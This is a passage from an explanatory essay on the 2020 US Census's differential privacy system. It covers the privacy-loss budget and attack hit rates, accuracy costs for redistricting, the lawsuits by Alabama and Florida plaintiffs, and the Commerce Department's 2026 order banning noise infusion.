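| 1% | 70% | 4.25 | 49% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 74% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96% | 3.18 | 84% | 2.13 |

Each value is the larger of two natural logarithms, one of the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate, and the other of the ratio of correct to wrong "no" rates. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first is larger. Hits are 70 times as frequent as false alarms, and the logarithm of 70 is 4.25. At 10%, the second is larger. The attacker answers "no" 90% of the time when "no" is right and about 4% of the time when "yes" is right, a ratio of about 24, whose logarithm is 3.18. This switch is why the equivalent ε for ρ falls and then rises again.

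Each of these numbers holds only at its own false-alarm rate, so none of them is the ε of the census. But they are on the familiar ε scale, which makes them easier to compare with figures for other systems than μ, the measure that Gomez and colleagues propose developers report for AI models.

The method still lets analysts choose false-alarm rates that make the result look better. Terada and colleagues used the same three rates as Kifer's team, and 1% is high for an attack on a whole country. If an attacker tested 331 million people and almost none of them had the trait in question, a 1% rate would produce about 3.3 million false matches.

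A cautious attacker would want far fewer false alarms. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, the Gaussian approximation gives a hit rate of only 0.7% and an equivalent ε of 8.8. The attack would miss almost everyone, but a "yes" would be much stronger evidence than at a false alarm rate of 1%. An agency that reported only false alarm rates from 1% to 10% would leave this out.

Measured by hit rates, the formal limit became tighter even though the announced budget had more than tripled since 2019. The ε values of the early demonstration files had a δ of zero, whereas the Bureau converted the later ones from ρ, beginning in September 2020. JASON calculated that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the first file's ε of 6.0 allowed a hit rate of 99.8% and an ε of 4.5 allowed 90%. The final ρ allowed 70%.

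The comparison shows only that the ε values published before and after the change of accounting cannot be read as one series. It doesn't show that the final data were safer, because the early files were much noisier and their limits also cover procedures that use the whole budget to expose one person.

### Attackers who want a single fact

All these hit rates are for two possible versions of Jessie's record that may differ in everything from her race to her home. Many attackers would already know most of her record and want one more item. Kifer and colleagues used the Bureau's allocation tables to calculate the guarantee for several such cases.

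The calculation counts only the queries whose answers would change. Suppose the attacker knows Jessie's optimised block group and wants to learn her block. Moving her to another block in the same group would not change any count for the group, tract, county or state. Only the answers to the block queries would change, and those queries have a combined ρ of 0.11.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Relevant ρ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
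|---|---|---|
| Block, within a known block group | 0.11 | 3% |
| Whether she is 18 or over, and her block within a known block group | 0.56 | 10% |
| Block, within a known tract | 0.93 | 17% |
| Race | 0.95 | 17% |
| Race, and her block within a known tract | 1.32 | 24% |
| Anything in the record | 2.63 | 49% |

Protection is strong in the first case, where the attacker does little better than guessing. Race is the more important test, because the attack on the 2010 data added race and ethnicity to the commercial files. The hit rate of 17% is about a third of the figure for the whole record, but a "yes" still multiplies the attacker's odds by 17.

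Someone who considers both race and exact location sensitive has to count both sets of queries, so their protection is weaker. Which row applies to Jessie depends on what she minds people learning, and no agency can decide that for her. Nobody could have calculated any of the rows from 19.61 alone, because the calculation also requires each query's share of the budget.

### Tighter accounting for a later file

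Terada and colleagues changed only how to report the Bureau's guarantee. Other researchers have shown that the same noise protects privacy better than that guarantee states. Combining ordinary Gaussian errors gives another Gaussian error, which makes the total privacy loss easy to calculate. Whole-number Gaussian errors lack this property, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains. The Bureau used ρ because it gives a safe upper limit without an exact calculation.

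*The 2020 US Decennial Census is more private than you (might) think* (Su, Su and Wang, 2025) examines the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, a later release from the 2020 Census. It analyses the combined noise directly, as a trade-off between false alarms and hits, and Terada and colleagues report that this yields a tighter guarantee than the published one. The Bureau could therefore have added less noise and still met the guarantee it announced. Unlike a loose conversion, which only misleads readers, loose accounting of this kind makes the data less accurate.

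Su, Su and Wang (2026) later computed the exact curves for the same file in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*. If their method also works for the redistricting data, it could replace the Gaussian approximation behind the 49% figure. Terada and colleagues expect the exact result to be close to the approximation, because Kifer's simulations were.

### What lies outside the 19.61

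The guarantee does not cover the invariants, which are the counts published exactly, under any form of accounting. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) shows that publishing these counts uses none of the privacy budget because the guarantee then applies only to comparisons between datasets that agree on them. If Jessie's record moved from Ohio to Texas and nothing else changed, both states' exact totals would change, and anyone could tell the two cases apart with certainty from the published data.

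Exact counts can therefore make a budget look better than it is. Declaring more counts exact can lower the reported privacy loss even if the procedure doesn't change. In the extreme case, an agency could declare every count exact, publish everything and report a loss of zero. Bailie and colleagues also analysed a form of record swapping similar to the 2010 method. If the Bureau had used it in 2020, the nominal budget would have been smaller than the one it actually used, but many more counts would have been exact. The researchers liken comparing budgets with different sets of exact counts to comparing sums of money in different currencies without an exchange rate.

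The privacy unit is also narrower than it looks. Bailie and colleagues identify it as a person's record after the Bureau has filled in missing answers, a step called imputation. If the Bureau used Jessie's answers to complete a neighbour's form, two records would contain her information, and a guarantee for one record would not fully cover it.

Above all, 19.61 leaves out four more sets of tables that the Bureau later produced from the same census:

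- The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File adds detail on people and homes, such as whether a home is owned, rented or vacant. Staff again looked for the smallest budget that would meet accuracy targets, according to *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023).
- Detailed File A counts people by detailed race and ethnicity, with a method described by Haney, Berghel and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTab-P*.
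- Detailed File B covers types of household, and whether they own or rent, by the householder's detailed race, ethnicity or tribe. Sexton, Berghel and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTab-H*, describe the method.
- The Supplemental File counts people in certain types of household and includes averages. Its method appears in Sexton, Berghel and colleagues (2025), in *PHSafe*.

The four later files all have guarantees expressed in ρ, so their budgets add to the redistricting file's 2.63. Bailie and colleagues combine the guarantees for the main 2020 releases into one statement for the whole census. If the four later files together had used as much ρ as the redistricting file, the total would be 5.26, and the Gaussian hit rate at 1% false alarms would rise from 49% to 82%.

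## What the noise cost in accuracy, and how the Bureau reported it

People outside the Bureau can't compare the published 2020 counts with the confidential records behind them, but they could compare the 2010 demonstration files with the official 2010 tables, area by area, and treat the differences as the accuracy lost to the new method. The Bureau released six sets of demonstration files for the redistricting data. The sixth used the final settings and came out on the same day as the redistricting data (US Census Bureau, *Production Settings Demonstration Data Released with Today's Redistricting Data*, 2021).

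Because of swapping, the official 2010 tables were a reliable yardstick for total and adult populations but not for race and ethnicity.

Wright and Irimata (2021), in *Empirical Study of Two Aspects of the Topdown Algorithm Output for Redistricting*, used the swapped tables anyway, although they worked at the Bureau. They wanted the public to be able to reproduce their results, and using the confidential counts would have meant another round of disclosure review. They tested the final settings, with an ε of 17.14 for persons, and found that every congressional and state legislative district met the Bureau's 5-point accuracy standard. Much smaller areas changed more. One of their examples is Loving County in Texas, which forms a single block group:

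| Loving County | Official 2010 table | Demonstration file |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 82 | 85 |
| Aged 18 and over | 73 | 67 |
| Hispanic | 18 | 13 |
| White, not Hispanic | 60 | 58 |
| Some other race, not Hispanic | 0 | 7 |

The first two rows show true errors, and together they imply that the number of children doubled from 9 to 18. The changes in the other rows may come partly from swapping.

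### The Bureau's error figures

The Bureau published its main error figures for the final settings in a fact sheet, *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data*. The figures cover total population, for which the 2010 baseline was exact. The averages below ignore whether the noise added people to an area or removed them.

| Type of area | Average error (people) | Range for the middle 90% of areas |
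|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | Exact |
| Counties | 1.8 | −4 to +4 |
| Towns, cities and similar places | 2.7 | −6 to +6 |
| All blocks with housing or group quarters | 4.9 | −11 to +10 |
| Blocks of 250 to 749 people | 13.5 | −34 to +7 |
| Blocks of about 2,000 people | 30.0 | −73 to +2 |

Counties were more accurate than blocks even in absolute terms, because the TopDown algorithm measures each level separately.

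The Bureau also compared the errors from privacy noise with the ordinary mistakes of a census. In its simulations, operational errors such as wrong answers changed the average county's count by 117 people, and coverage errors (people missed or counted wrongly) changed it by 964. Those estimates depend on the simulations' assumptions, but they are so much larger than the noise in county totals that the noise hardly matters. For blocks, the Bureau found that privacy protection and ordinary mistakes caused errors of similar size.

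Counts were less accurate for types of area that the Bureau had not tuned the system for. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2023) gives an average error of 23 people for elementary school districts, about eight times the average for towns and cities. In districts with fewer than 1,000 residents, the error averaged 4.9% of the population, and the published count was 2.2% too high on average.

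The ranges for larger blocks are also lopsided because of the bias from removing negative counts. A block of about 2,000 people could easily lose 50 but almost never gained more than a few.

The Bureau acknowledged that the fact sheet's ranges describe how errors varied across areas in one run of the system, not how the error in a particular town would vary if the Bureau ran the system again. A town with an unusual boundary or racial mix might get a similar error every time, and the ranges would not show it.

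Some errors were visible in the 2020 data without any baseline. Roll Call's *Redistricting to test new Census method for protecting user data* (2021) described a wooded block in Jefferson County, New York, where sixteen children appeared to live without an adult. The Bureau later counted such cases:

| Implausible result in the 2020 data | Blocks | Block groups | Counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in households, but no occupied homes | 392,921 | 223 | 0 |
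| More households than people living in them | 220,954 | 60 | 0 |
| Occupied homes, but nobody in households | 91,415 | 30 | 0 |
| Everyone under 18 | 101,127 | 27 | 0 |

The first kind alone affected 6.8% of blocks. The Bureau advised users not to rely on data for individual blocks and to combine blocks into larger areas. This was a loss for anyone who had used the exact block populations from earlier censuses, although counting errors had always made those figures less certain than they looked.

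### Redistricting at three budgets

States use the data to draw districts, which often cut across the areas that the Bureau measured. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested the demonstration files with total budgets of 4.5 and 12.2, and added results for 19.61 after the last file came out. They used computers to draw thousands of realistic district maps from each version of the 2010 data and checked the maps against the official counts.

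| | ε = 4.5 | ε = 12.2 | ε = 19.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss in an existing congressional district | 3,996 people | 2,153 | 216 |
| Largest gain | 3,805 people | 2,164 | 319 |
| Voters whose race an analyst would predict wrongly | 15.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |

The first two rows cover 70 congressional districts in nine states. From April to August 2021, the largest errors fell to between a tenth and a seventh of their former size. The Bureau had increased the privacy budget and changed the algorithm at the same time, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget.

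Small errors still matter where the law requires districts to be nearly equal in population. Kenny and colleagues drew 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts from the ε = 12.2 data, allowing each district's population to differ from the average by at most 0.1%. By the official counts, 9,915 of the maps broke that limit. They ran a similar test on Louisiana's state senate at ε = 19.61. Most maps drawn to a 5% tolerance stayed within it, but maps drawn to stricter tolerances often failed.

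They also found that in the earlier files, precincts with a mix of White and non-White residents tended to lose people compared with more uniform precincts. The Bureau changed the adjustment to correct this bias and largely removed it from areas that the system measured directly, such as census tracts. The system did not measure voting precincts directly, and their bias persisted at ε = 19.61, at about half its earlier size. Kenny and colleagues doubted that any increase in the budget would remove it.

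Their most troubling example is the school board of East Ramapo, New York, where a court had found that the election system violated the Voting Rights Act. The researchers predicted each voter's race from the voter's name and the racial mix of the block, then simulated 10,000 ways to divide the school district into nine wards. Of the maps with two majority-minority wards in the official data, 58% appeared to have fewer at a privacy budget of ε = 12.2, and 80% did at ε = 19.61. No map at either budget appeared to have more such wards than in the official data.

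The larger budget therefore brought no improvement in this case. This is less surprising because the Bureau allocated most of the increase to areas larger than blocks. But the two percentages come from separately simulated maps, and swapping had altered the race data in the baseline. The researchers warned against generalising from one school district.

Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) reported more reassuring results in *Census TopDown*, although they tested much noisier data. They used reconstructed 2010 records for Texas as the input, so they knew exactly what the algorithm had changed. They ran an early version of the algorithm 16 times for each of 20 ways to divide the budget. The total ε was 10, but they gave most of it to the national level and left only 0.25 to 2 for states and smaller areas.

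In Dallas County districts of about 13,000 people, with an ε of 1 below the national level, the errors were in the low hundreds, or one or two per cent. Districts made from whole tracts had smaller errors than districts that split tracts. The adjustment tended to move the errors in neighbouring tracts in the same direction, so they cancelled less than independent errors would.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a standard method for showing that voting is racially polarised. An analyst plots each precinct's Hispanic share against its vote for a candidate and fits a line, whose slope indicates how differently the groups vote. The noise flattened the line, which would make polarisation harder to prove. However, most of this effect came from tiny precincts. It almost vanished when the analyst weighted precincts by votes cast, which is good practice even without noise, or left out the smallest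 ones.

The two teams disagreed partly about how much error is tolerable. More than half the states draw congressional districts that differ by no more than one person, and Kenny and colleagues treated a failure to meet the existing standard as a harm. Cohen and colleagues replied, in effect, that census counts were never accurate enough to justify such precision. Given the Bureau's estimates of coverage error, I find that statistical argument convincing, but it doesn't help a state that has to defend its map in court, where the census count is the accepted measure.

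Mueller and Santos-Lozada argued in June 2021 that the proposed method was biased against rural and non-White populations. Their paper appeared before the last demonstration file, so they could not have tested the final settings. "Bias" can mean that some groups have larger errors or that their errors tend to go in one direction. Users had told the Bureau that early versions in effect moved people from cities to rural areas, and from larger racial groups to smaller ones. That would raise rural counts while making them less reliable.

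### The noisy measurement files

These studies could measure the total change in a count, but not how much of it came from the noise and how much from the adjustment. That required the noisy measurements, which are the system's answers after it adds noise and before it removes negative counts. The Bureau had not published these measurements for 2020 or for the 2010 demonstration files.

Justin Phillips, a researcher who uses census data, asked for both sets under the Freedom of Information Act in July 2022 and sued in October. His complaint, *Justin H. Phillips v. United States Bureau of the Census*, argued that the adjustment distorted counts according to an area's population density and diversity, and that the public could not tell by how much. On 1 December the Bureau refused the request and said that it had deleted the 2010 file and that the law exempted the 2020 file from release.

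The Bureau changed its position within weeks. According to the American Redistricting Project, it announced in January 2023 that it would recreate and publish the 2010 file, and in March that it would publish the 2020 file too. Phillips dropped the suit two weeks later. The Bureau's *Just Released* (2023) reports that the 2010 file came out on 3 April and the 2020 file on 15 June. States had received the data for redistricting nearly two years earlier.

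The formal guarantee already covered the 2020 measurements, so publishing them used none of the privacy budget. But to recreate the 2010 file, the Bureau had to draw new noise and apply it to the same 2010 records, so under the rule of composition the privacy losses of the two runs add up. The Bureau could have avoided the second loss by keeping the first file.

The second run turned out to be useful to researchers. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, used the two independent runs to estimate errors against the confidential counts, which they could not see. Their method starts from the fact that the noise averages zero. For a large set of areas,

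average bias ≈ average of (published count − noisy count)

The true count is part of both terms, so it cancels out. Whatever difference remains on average comes from the adjustment. To estimate the typical size of the error as well as its direction, they compared the published counts from one run with the noisy counts from the other:

mean squared error ≈ average of (published count − noisy count)² − σ²

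Here σ² is the noise variance, which the Bureau publishes. Suppose the average squared difference is 109 and the noise accounts for 100 of it. The published counts then have a mean squared error of 9, or a typical error of 3 people. The same formula works for the swapped tables, so releasing the noisy files also let outsiders measure the accuracy of the old, secret method. Kenny and colleagues knew of no error figures the Bureau had published for swapping.

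The estimates are unreliable when the noise is large, because they depend on a small difference between two large numbers. Of the researchers' 40 estimates for TopDown across racial groups and types of area, 4 were negative. A squared error can't be negative, so the researchers set those to zero.

### Noise, adjustment and swapping compared

For total population, where the true 2010 count is public, no estimation was necessary. Kenny and colleagues compared the final settings with Bureau estimates of ordinary mistakes:

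| Source of error in a block's total population | Average error (people) |
|---|---|
| Swapping | 0 |
| Operational mistakes | 1.5 |
| Published TopDown counts | 4.9 |
| Coverage mistakes | 5.5 |
| Noisy measurements before adjustment | 39.1 |

The adjustment therefore introduces bias but removes most of the noise. The noisy block totals were inaccurate because almost all of the budget for blocks went to the query for all 2,016 cells, and an estimate of a block's total combines many of those cells. The adjustment improves the estimate by using the more accurate counts for larger areas and ruling out negative numbers. An average error of 39 people is larger than the population of the median inhabited block, which is 23.

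The published error is still large for a block. Kenny and colleagues calculate that privacy protection raised the variance of block population counts about 75% above the level caused by ordinary mistakes. Counts by race were typically off by about 3 people per block, which can be more than the number of people in a small group there.

The average bias was small. Small blocks, block groups and precincts gained about two or three people, and large ones lost a similar number. Precincts and block groups that were between 30% and 70% non-White lost one to three people on average, a weaker form of the pattern from 2021. But the two runs provide some evidence that individual areas had larger biases, which the averages hide. If the errors were purely random, they would be uncorrelated between runs, but for the voting-age population of towns and cities the correlation was 0.63.

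Kenny and colleagues square the correlation between runs, 0.63, and conclude that about 40% of the variance in the towns' errors is systematic. I think that understates it. If each town's error is the sum of a fixed part and an independent random part, the correlation equals the systematic share, which would be 63%. For the total population of tracts, which the system measured directly, the correlation was close to zero.

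The Bureau's engineers had seen the problem during development. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* attributes the bias in totals to the ban on negative counts and the requirement that the system produce a list of person records, rather than to differential privacy. That is a fair description of the software, but the noise is what makes counts negative. The engineers also found that, with an early rounding method, some results became less accurate as the budget grew through a middle range. They fixed this, but it shows that accuracy depends on the details of the algorithm as well as the published ε.

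Compared with swapping, the new system, TopDown, did better than many of its critics had expected. Kenny and colleagues found that the two methods caused errors of similar size in counts by race and ethnicity, with little average bias in either. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to make counts too high for White people and too low for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, and TopDown had less bias. Swapping was clearly more accurate for total and adult populations.

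*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) describes a working version of swapping built from Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with employees. Even when swapping and TopDown produced errors of similar size, the direction of the bias could differ, so the two methods may not affect the same people. The comparison is limited because the original method is still secret, and nobody outside the Bureau can confirm that the rebuilt version matches it.

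Whether the new method was worth adopting also depends on how much more privacy it provided for a similar amount of error. In the Bureau's trial, the attack identified far fewer people from tables protected by differential privacy than from the original 2010 tables. Kenny and colleagues were less impressed, because analysts could predict voters' race about as well from the new data as from the old. But those predictions rely on names and the racial mix of neighbourhoods, a kind of general inference that differential privacy is not designed to prevent. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) makes a related point, describing the guarantee as relative rather than absolute.

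Ordinary data errors can also do more harm than privacy noise. Steed and colleagues (2022) studied federal school funding, which depends on census estimates of poverty. They found that privacy noise misdirected some money, but existing errors in the data misdirected far more. They tested their own differentially private mechanism, not the TopDown algorithm or its budget.

The Census Bureau (2023) reported the average error in a later file, Detailed File A, relative to the census records themselves rather than the swapped baseline. The file counts people by detailed race and ethnicity. For example, the published number of women aged 45 to 64 in Cook County, Illinois, who reported only Hungarian origin is 667, and users can expect the number in the census records to be within about four or five of that.

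## How the published budget was defended, and the 2026 ban on noise

The first lawsuit against the noise came before the Bureau had decided how much to add. On 10 March 2021, the state of Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two Alabama voters sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data. A group of Florida Republicans sued over the same method in 2025. The judges in both cases ruled against the plaintiffs without deciding whether the method was lawful. The Commerce Department banned the method in June 2026.

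### Alabama's challenge

The Census Act entitles states to population tables for redistricting, and the plaintiffs argued that this gave states a right to tables unaltered by unlawful statistical methods. They also argued that the Bureau had adopted the method arbitrarily and without following the required steps, violating the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Finally, they argued that skewed data would dilute some people's votes, violating the Fifth Amendment. They called the size of the budget, ε, "immaterial" and held that the noise was unlawful at any setting.

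In *The State of Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama summarised the Bureau's evidence. The Bureau argued that faster computers had made reconstruction attacks a serious threat, and that differential privacy could counter them while keeping the data more useful than suppression or heavier swapping would. On 9 June it notified the court that it had set the final budget far above that of the demonstration files Alabama had seen, so the data would be more accurate than those files and adequate for complying with the Voting Rights Act.

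The judges refused the injunction on 29 June, for different reasons depending on the plaintiff and the claim:

- **The state** had sued under a 1997 law that lets any "person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method in the census go to court. The law's definition covers residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress, but does not mention states.
- **Aderholt and the voters** did fit the definition, but they could not show that the noise would harm them. The Bureau had not yet released the data, so any loss of votes or federal money was a guess. Even the plaintiffs' expert had found that small places tended to gain people in the demonstration files.
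- **The complaint about procedure** described a real injury, but the plaintiffs had waited too long to claim an emergency. They sued 42 months after the Bureau announced the method and 27 months after it published its formal plan.

The judges let the procedural complaint go forward and expected that the voters might return to court once the data were released. But the case was dismissed on 9 September 2021, four weeks after the release, leaving the plaintiffs free to sue again, according to the case record *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021).

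Openness helped the Bureau here. It had announced its plans early, so the plaintiffs' challenge came late. It had also published the budgets of the demonstration files, which let it show that Alabama's evidence came from much noisier data than the state would receive. But the judges accepted the Bureau's assurance that the final data would be good enough. They didn't examine the privacy budget of 19.61 because they didn't need to.

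### The Florida suit

Two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued on 15 September 2025, and Representative Byron Donalds joined them in November. Perry (2026), in *Federal court nixes challenge by Byron Donalds, GOP college groups*, reports that the case came from America First Legal, a conservative organisation co-founded by White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller. The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and a form of imputation. When a dormitory or nursing home reported no residents, the Bureau had estimated the number from data on other such places. The plaintiffs alleged that the two methods had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. They sought a new 2020 count without either method and a bar on both in 2030.

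The Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, opposed them. In its *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the department's lawyers explained that the noise could not have taken a seat from Florida. The state totals contained no noise, and the Bureau had published them in April 2021, two months before it chose the settings for the noise. The imputation had added 16,500 people to Florida's count. The lawyers also explained that the Bureau had used noise in some form since 1990 because it allowed the release of data on small areas without putting respondents at risk. Less than six months later, the same department banned noise, though defending a past census had not committed it to using noise in the next one.

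The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* on 3 February 2026. The plaintiffs had four years to sue, starting no later than the release of the redistricting data on 12 August 2021, and they missed the deadline by 34 days. An earlier case had suggested that the four-year period might start later for a violation that conceals itself. The judges remarked that nobody had made this claim about the "well-documented and publicized methods of the census". An agency that kept its method secret would find it harder to rely on that remark.

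The plaintiffs' next complaint dropped differential privacy and concentrated on imputation. On 7 July the judges dismissed that too, in a second opinion under the same title (2026), and this time closed the case for good. They found it speculative whether imputation had raised or lowered Florida's count relative to other states. The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The government's reply, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, by Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, lists only two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. The Supreme Court docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed the appeal for the justices' conference of 13 November and showed no decision as of 28 November.

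The plaintiffs had asked a court to keep noise out of the 2030 Census. The Commerce Department ordered this itself while the case was pending, so noise is no longer at issue in the case.

### The belief in exact counts

Alabama's claim that the size of ε didn't matter makes sense if a census count is an exact fact until someone alters it. The technology scholar danah boyd and the computer scientist Jayshree Sarathy examined this belief in *Differential Perspectives* (2022), an essay based partly on fieldwork among the people involved. They call it a "statistical imaginary", a shared picture of the census as a set of precise facts. Specialists knew that the data contained errors and estimates, but most users could keep believing in the picture as long as they could ignore them. Differential privacy made the uncertainty visible to everyone, and users lost trust in both the data and the Bureau.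 According to boyd and Sarathy, better software or clearer explanations could not restore that trust, and users and the Bureau would need a new shared understanding of what census figures are.

The Florida suit fits this account well. The plaintiffs objected from the start to both noise and imputation, each of which departs from a plain headcount. When they dropped their claims about noise, they widened their attack on imputation from dormitories and nursing homes to the whole count. The Bureau's follow-up survey found that the 2020 count included 10.9 million people, or 3.4% of the total, whose characteristics the Bureau had filled in entirely by imputation. Leaving them out would not have made the count more accurate, because an occupied home left blank is counted as having no residents. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticised the noise, rejected the attack on imputation. In The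 Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), he warned that ending imputation would undercount places where many people do not respond, particularly the South and rural areas.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June. It applies to every statistical product released by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. There are exceptions for data that these agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and for commissioned work that uses no confidential data. For everything else, the order ranks the methods of protecting confidentiality:

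1. **Coarsening** is the preferred method. It means publishing less detail, for example by rounding counts, grouping ages into ranges or merging areas.
2. **Suppression**, or withholding figures, is a last resort. Agencies may use it only where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.
3. **Noise infusion**, or adding random values, is forbidden for all products.

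The order makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective" and declares that any noise is inconsistent with the department's policies. It contains no explanation of why noise is less accurate than the alternatives, no evidence about the 2020 data, and no mention of the words "differential privacy". It also does not relax Title 13. Before releasing a product, each agency's director must work with the department's lawyers to evaluate the laws that apply to that product.

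Besides the 2020 method, the ban rules out a return to record swapping, which the Census Bureau used in 2010, because *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, posted in August 2026, classes swapping as noise. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, reasoned that swapping changes the values in protected records (quoted in Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). The Bureau also can't use synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as the final protection for a published product.

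Probabilistic rounding is a borderline case that shows how hard the definition is to apply. A true count of 12 might have a 60% chance of becoming 10 and a 40% chance of becoming 15. The published figure is then off by a random amount, just as it would be with added noise. But the Bureau treats the method as coarsening and permits it outside the 2030 Census if the committee that set the 2020 budget approves each use.

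Products will change at different speeds:

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| 2020 Census and other data already published | None |
| 2030 Census | Demonstration data from mid-2027, decisions in 2028 |
| American Community Survey, a continuous household survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for a substitute for noise |
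| Job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until the states that require it revise their agreements |

Researchers who work with confidential records in the government's secure data centres may still use noise in their own papers. Bureau staff may also use it in journal articles if they state that the views are their own.

### The reasons officials gave

The order gave no explanation, but the Bureau provided one in its August post. The Bureau wrote that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and that accuracy was now the top priority. The post included no measurements to support these concerns.

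Officials went further at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston on 2 August, where they took questions for more than an hour. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, called the order a blunt statement that the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". This is very close to the belief that boyd and Sarathy described. Another argument at the session was that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. This is true of a single figure, since users can see that a cell is blank but can't distinguish a noisy count of 7 from an exact one. But anyone could calculate the typical size of the 2020 noise from the published budget, while nobody can tell from a blank cell how much is missing.

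Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on data policy, understood that no product would end because of the order. The officials did not promise that the products would keep their present detail. Reconstructing or re-identifying a person's answers remains unacceptable, so if the published figures have to be closer to the records, they must be fewer or broader. "There will be consequences," said Michael Hawes, who chaired the session and co-wrote the Bureau's 2023 defence of the 2020 system. "That's unavoidable." In its post, the Bureau concedes that it may publish less data, especially for small areas and small groups. A table can therefore remain in publication but lose the rows that a tribal government or a rural county used.

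### The critics' case

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher and consultant, expects future releases to be useless compared with past ones, very unsafe, or possibly both. He argues that each published table gives an attacker an equation about the hidden records, and that exact tables make the equations much easier to solve. Noise forces the attacker to work with probabilities. Without noise, an agency can safely publish a few broad figures, but the census consists of a huge number of figures about small groups.

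Suppression, or withholding some figures, is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose a block group of three blocks has 40 residents aged 65 or over. The agency publishes that total and the counts for the two larger blocks, 20 and 15, but withholds the count for the smallest. Anyone can subtract to find that it is 5. To protect it, the agency must also withhold the total or a second block's count. A census counts the same people in tables by age, race, household and area, so exact figures in one table may reveal a figure withheld from another.

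Rounding can fail just as badly. Suppose the agency rounds the number of people aged 65 or over in the same block of twelve to the nearest five. If the attacker knows that two of Jessie's eleven neighbours are 65 or over, the true count is 2 or 3. These round to 0 and 5, so the published figure reveals with certainty whether Jessie is 65 or over. If the attacker knows that four of the neighbours are, the true count is 4 or 5. Both round to 5, so the attacker learns nothing.

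Jessie's protection therefore depends on her neighbours' ages. Fixed rounding also breaks the differential privacy inequality for every finite ε, because an output can be certain with one dataset and impossible with another that differs in one person's record. An agency that relies on fixed rounding therefore has no privacy budget to publish, however carefully it chooses its rules. Hart lists what will replace formal privacy accounting among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer.

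Desfontaines also disputes that the Bureau sacrificed accuracy for elegant mathematics. He argues that it picked the method that kept the data most useful among those that stopped the attack on the 2010 data. The Bureau's trial supports him on the choice between differential privacy and heavier swapping. He admits he does not know why the department imposed the ban. He wonders whether officials want data that would help political operatives gerrymander, or less data on unfairness between groups, but offers no evidence for either motive.

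Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that economists and other researchers also fear losing detail, because broader figures will hide conditions in local labour markets and make it harder to evaluate tax policy and public programmes. Wang (2026) reported for NPR, in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, that states may also get less data for redistricting. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and had consulted experts adequately. Others objected that it had changed the rules for so many products without a public comment period.

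### The case for the order

The best argument for the order is honesty towards the reader. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no side, points out that coarsening and suppression "do not publish altered values". If five residents are 65 or over, a table that gives "fewer than ten" is still true, whereas noise could change the count to a false "seven". Few people who look up their town know what a noise distribution is, but they can take "fewer than ten" at face value. They also won't find impossible results, such as a block inhabited only by children. According to Brookings, supporters of the older methods find them more transparent and easier to understand.

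This works well for ranges, but less well for rounding, which is also one of the order's preferred methods. A count of 12 published as 10 is an altered value unless the reader knows the rule. Rounding errors also accumulate. If a mapmaker builds a district from 2,500 blocks, with each block's count rounded to the nearest five, the total will typically be off by about 70 people, assuming that the errors are independent and every remainder is equally common. The Bureau could avoid this by publishing exact totals for larger areas, but an attacker could use those totals as equations.

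A second argument is about who should set the budget. The Data Foundation regards the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a value judgement, which accountable officials may legitimately make. Only career executives had a vote on the 2020 budget. Hart, speaking from the floor in Boston, called ε a policy decision that "hides" as a technical one. Hawes agreed at the same session that finding the best balance is "inherently a policy decision". Hart's criticism is only partly fair to the Bureau, since its handbook and the department's 2025 brief both describe the budget as a policy choice.

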